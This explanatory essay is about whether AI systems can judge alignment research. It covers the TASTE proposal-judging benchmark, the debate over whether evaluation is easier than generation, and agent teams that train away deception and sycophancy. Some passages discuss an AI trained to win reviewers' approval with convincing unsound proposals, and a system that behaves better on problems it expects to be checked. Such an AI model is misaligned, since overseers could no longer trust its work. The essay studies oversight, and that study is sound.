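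On the 18 pairs that shared a question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% when they could see the question. Fable 5 scored 31%. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, or about three of the 18 pairs. A funder using an AI judge could try leaving out the text of its call for proposals, unless it also wants to judge how well proposals fit the call.

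The models also seem to have given novelty too little weight. Baig and colleagues asked five of them separately which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to complete and which was newer. The models' preferences closely followed their ratings of importance, but the researchers' preferences hardly did. The researchers tended to prefer proposals the models rated as newer, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, while the models showed almost no such tendency.

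Always picking the proposal that these models judged more novel would match the researchers' choice about two thirds of the time, more often than any model did when asked directly which proposal was better. This pattern needs checking on new proposals, because the team found it in the same 92 pairs. It also differs from the medical-school result, where evaluators penalized novelty. The difference may arise because these researchers had instructions to mark down ideas that published papers had already covered.

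### Whether the test uses the right yardstick

Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 official answers, and one of them supplied 38. In 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with the other judges' scores went against the official answer, so an AI judge lost a point for siding with the majority. This probably did not lower Fable 5's score much, since it would still get about 60% if those 16 answers were reversed and the ties left out.

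Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each, so 40 of the 92 pairs depend on one or two people's opinions of them. Without those pairs, the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. This narrows the gap from 17 points to 8, but leaves only 52 pairs.

The test also leaves out the close calls that funders face near the funding line, as the tests on citation counts did. Almost three quarters of the researchers' scores were 2s or 3s, so a gap of two points usually means one proposal was unusually good or bad. On pairs from different questions, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

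The 77% is also not the highest score a judge could get. Suppose that the official answer and the other researchers' comparison are each right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They will then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.77 when p is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match the official answers 87% of the time.

When the team announced the test on an online forum, one reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. A team member replied that giving a model more time to reason was a better equivalent than staging a discussion, but accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed on 59% of pairs that came from different questions and had a two-point gap. Those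 were not the same pairs, but the figure suggests that researchers working alone might have done no better than Fable 5.

Another reader thought neither side got a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. This is a good reason not to treat either score as the best that side could do. A funder deciding whether to fund two people for four months would presumably spend longer on each proposal.

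The test also does not show whether AI judges favour AI-written proposals, because all of its proposals were written by AI. In a separate exercise, the team compared AI-written and human-written proposals, and researchers preferred each about half of the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half of the time, so their preferences may have been mostly noise. In December 2025 the team entered two AI-written proposals in the fellowship's real selection round without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed, and one came 37th out of 74 while the other came last.

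The main limitation is that nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would succeed. When language technology researchers carried out AI-written ideas, the scores experts had given those ideas beforehand predicted the results poorly.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

If AI systems do alignment research, someone has to be able to tell whether it is good. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that researchers can build an AI system good enough to help find better methods, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he was optimistic partly because "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research.

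There is a good case for this view. A judge only has to recognise a good idea, which is usually easier than having one. The judge can also reject many good proposals without much harm, as long as few bad ones get through, because an AI system can easily write more. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment unaided must already believe that those researchers can recognise a colleague's solution.

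Leike's more recent post, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), sets an even easier goal. It argues that researchers only need an AI system that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field, and they can already measure progress in several areas of alignment research.

The rule that judging work is easier than producing it has exceptions. One example from the discussion in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike replied that the exceptions matter only if they include things people want AI to do, and that academic research is not an exception.

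A more serious objection, from a reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that choosing strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. On this view, judging only seems easy because most of the research people judge comes from colleagues who are trying to be right.

Invented figures can illustrate how much that could matter. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of sound proposals, and the share of unsound ones they accept depends on who wrote them.

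| Source of the proposals | Sound proposals | Unsound ones the reviewer accepts | Accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful researchers | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| An AI system that writes ideas almost at random | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| An AI system trained to win the reviewer's approval | 10% | 50% | 17% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the first two rows, but most of the accepted proposals are right in the first and wrong in the second. In the third row, the AI system has as many good ideas as the researchers, but training has made its bad ones convincing. A reviewer who had only seen proposals from the first group would trust the other two far too much.

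People who agree with Leike can answer that reviewers could get more time and help. A month of study may reveal flaws that a ten-minute reading misses. Researchers are also developing ways for AI to help human judges, called scalable oversight. For example, two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, or a system can break a difficult judgement into smaller ones.

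Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far these methods can go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if the task were broken into pieces and AI systems debated the points for them.

His example is the closest this dispute comes to the question of public panels. Neither TASTE nor the comparison of ideas by their results, described below, asked members of the public or scientists from other fields to judge alignment proposals. Carlsmith suggests that researchers could test such people by withholding recent string-theory results from an AI system's training, then seeing whether physicists who do not know string theory could use the system to reach the same results. An equivalent test on alignment would need questions whose answers researchers already agree on.

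TASTE gives neither side much support. The researchers' low agreement before discussion shows that judging was not easy for them, but they had only a few minutes for each proposal and no results. Checking a finished experiment is usually easier than predicting whether it will work. The dispute is therefore hardest to settle for conceptual proposals, which may never produce an experiment to check in time.

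### Judging the author as well as the proposal

Carlsmith offers a way around part of the problem by separating two things a judge can evaluate, the output (such as a proposal or paper) and the process that produced it. The process includes who wrote the work, what they were trying to do and how reliable they have been.

People usually judge a story and the person telling it together. If a suspect gives the police a long and consistent alibi, a detective may believe it partly because the detective thinks few people could invent one so detailed. The same alibi from a superintelligent AI would be much weaker evidence, since the AI could easily invent the details.

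In the invented table, knowing about the process means knowing which row a proposal belongs to. Grant reviewers learn this from an applicant's record, but an AI system has no record of honest work on problems that nobody can check.

Carlsmith suggests two substitutes. The first is to study how an AI system behaves as tasks get harder. Suppose researchers can check its answers to easy and moderately difficult physics problems but not to the hardest ones. They can train it on the easy problems, see whether it stays reliable on the moderate ones, and use the result as evidence of its reliability on the hardest. The second is to develop tools that reveal what the system is trying to do.

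Carlsmith acknowledges that both have weaknesses. Researchers have to predict that what they find on problems they can check will hold for problems they can't, and they may learn too late that they were wrong. The evidence would also mislead them if a system deliberately behaved better on the problems it expected them to check. Tools that reveal a system's aims would help with this, but Carlsmith does not know how far they will develop.

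A reader of Leike's 2026 post warned that if one AI model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research and judging, a whole field could share their errors without anyone noticing. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. The reader thought that checking only the parts of a project that obviously need judgement would not help much, because every part involves small judgements, such as which results to plot.

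Leike admits that his team has made little progress on tasks without clear right answers, despite working on them for much of 2025, and that research taste could hold back automation. But he thinks judgements of taste take up a small part of researchers' time. An AI system with mediocre taste could try many ideas, including dull ones, and researchers could pick out the interesting results and have the system repeat them.

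### Comparing ideas by their results

Leike's strategy depends on trying ideas with few resources, which is possible for some alignment problems. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a comparison of this kind, also from Anthropic's fellowship, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten undesirable behaviours that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The task was to find a way of training a small model that reduced the behaviour without making the model much less capable.

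The AI researchers were teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had published on the behaviour in question and had up to eight hours per idea. The team carried out these ideas and scored them in the same way.

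Each behaviour had several tests. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the n results by multiplying them together and taking the nth root (the geometric mean). A method that makes no progress on one test therefore scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

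The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both improved every test and kept the model's general abilities intact.

The comparison favoured the AI researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not see any results or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was one of about 150. Even if ideas from both sources were equally good on average and their scores varied by the same amount, the best of 150 would be expected to beat the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, by about 1.6 standard deviations.

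The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of trying many ideas and learning from the results than for AI having better ideas. Using agents to try many ideas is still useful, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers were paid $150. In a second experiment, 30 new AI runs each started from one of the human ideas and 30 others chose their own starting point. The two sets did about equally well, so starting from an experienced researcher's idea gave the agents no detectable advantage.

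When an experiment takes half an hour, it is easier to try proposals than to judge them well. But the projects in Anthropic's fellowship take one or two people four months and may use $60,000 of computing or more. Trying 150 of them would take at least 50 person-years and, at that rate, $9 million of computing. Somebody has to choose among proposals like these before seeing any results, and TASTE tries to measure that skill.

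Even a measured result can mislead if the measure is too narrow. A team of agents tried to make a model resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, but could see its score on only one test. Its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but only 2% on a second test of the same weakness, and it made the model worse on a third.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with better scores did better in a separate audit, in which another AI system held test conversations with the trained model. For deception, on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a method near the bottom of the ranking got 8.1, one near the middle got 5.4, and the top-ranked method got 5.7. For hidden instructions, nearly all of the improvement again came in the lower half of the ranking. With four methods for each behaviour, this is weak evidence, but it resembles the pattern among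 grant reviewers, who are better at spotting weak proposals than at ordering strong ones.

In a small test of novelty covering two behaviours, Chen and colleagues let agents try a method only if an AI judge, searching earlier papers, found it surprising enough. The winning methods were more novel than both the usual AI winners and the human ideas, and scored as well or better on the main tests. In the separate audit, the novel method for reducing power-seeking was much safer than the usual winner, but the one for reducing sycophancy was worse than the usual winner and barely improved on the untrained model.
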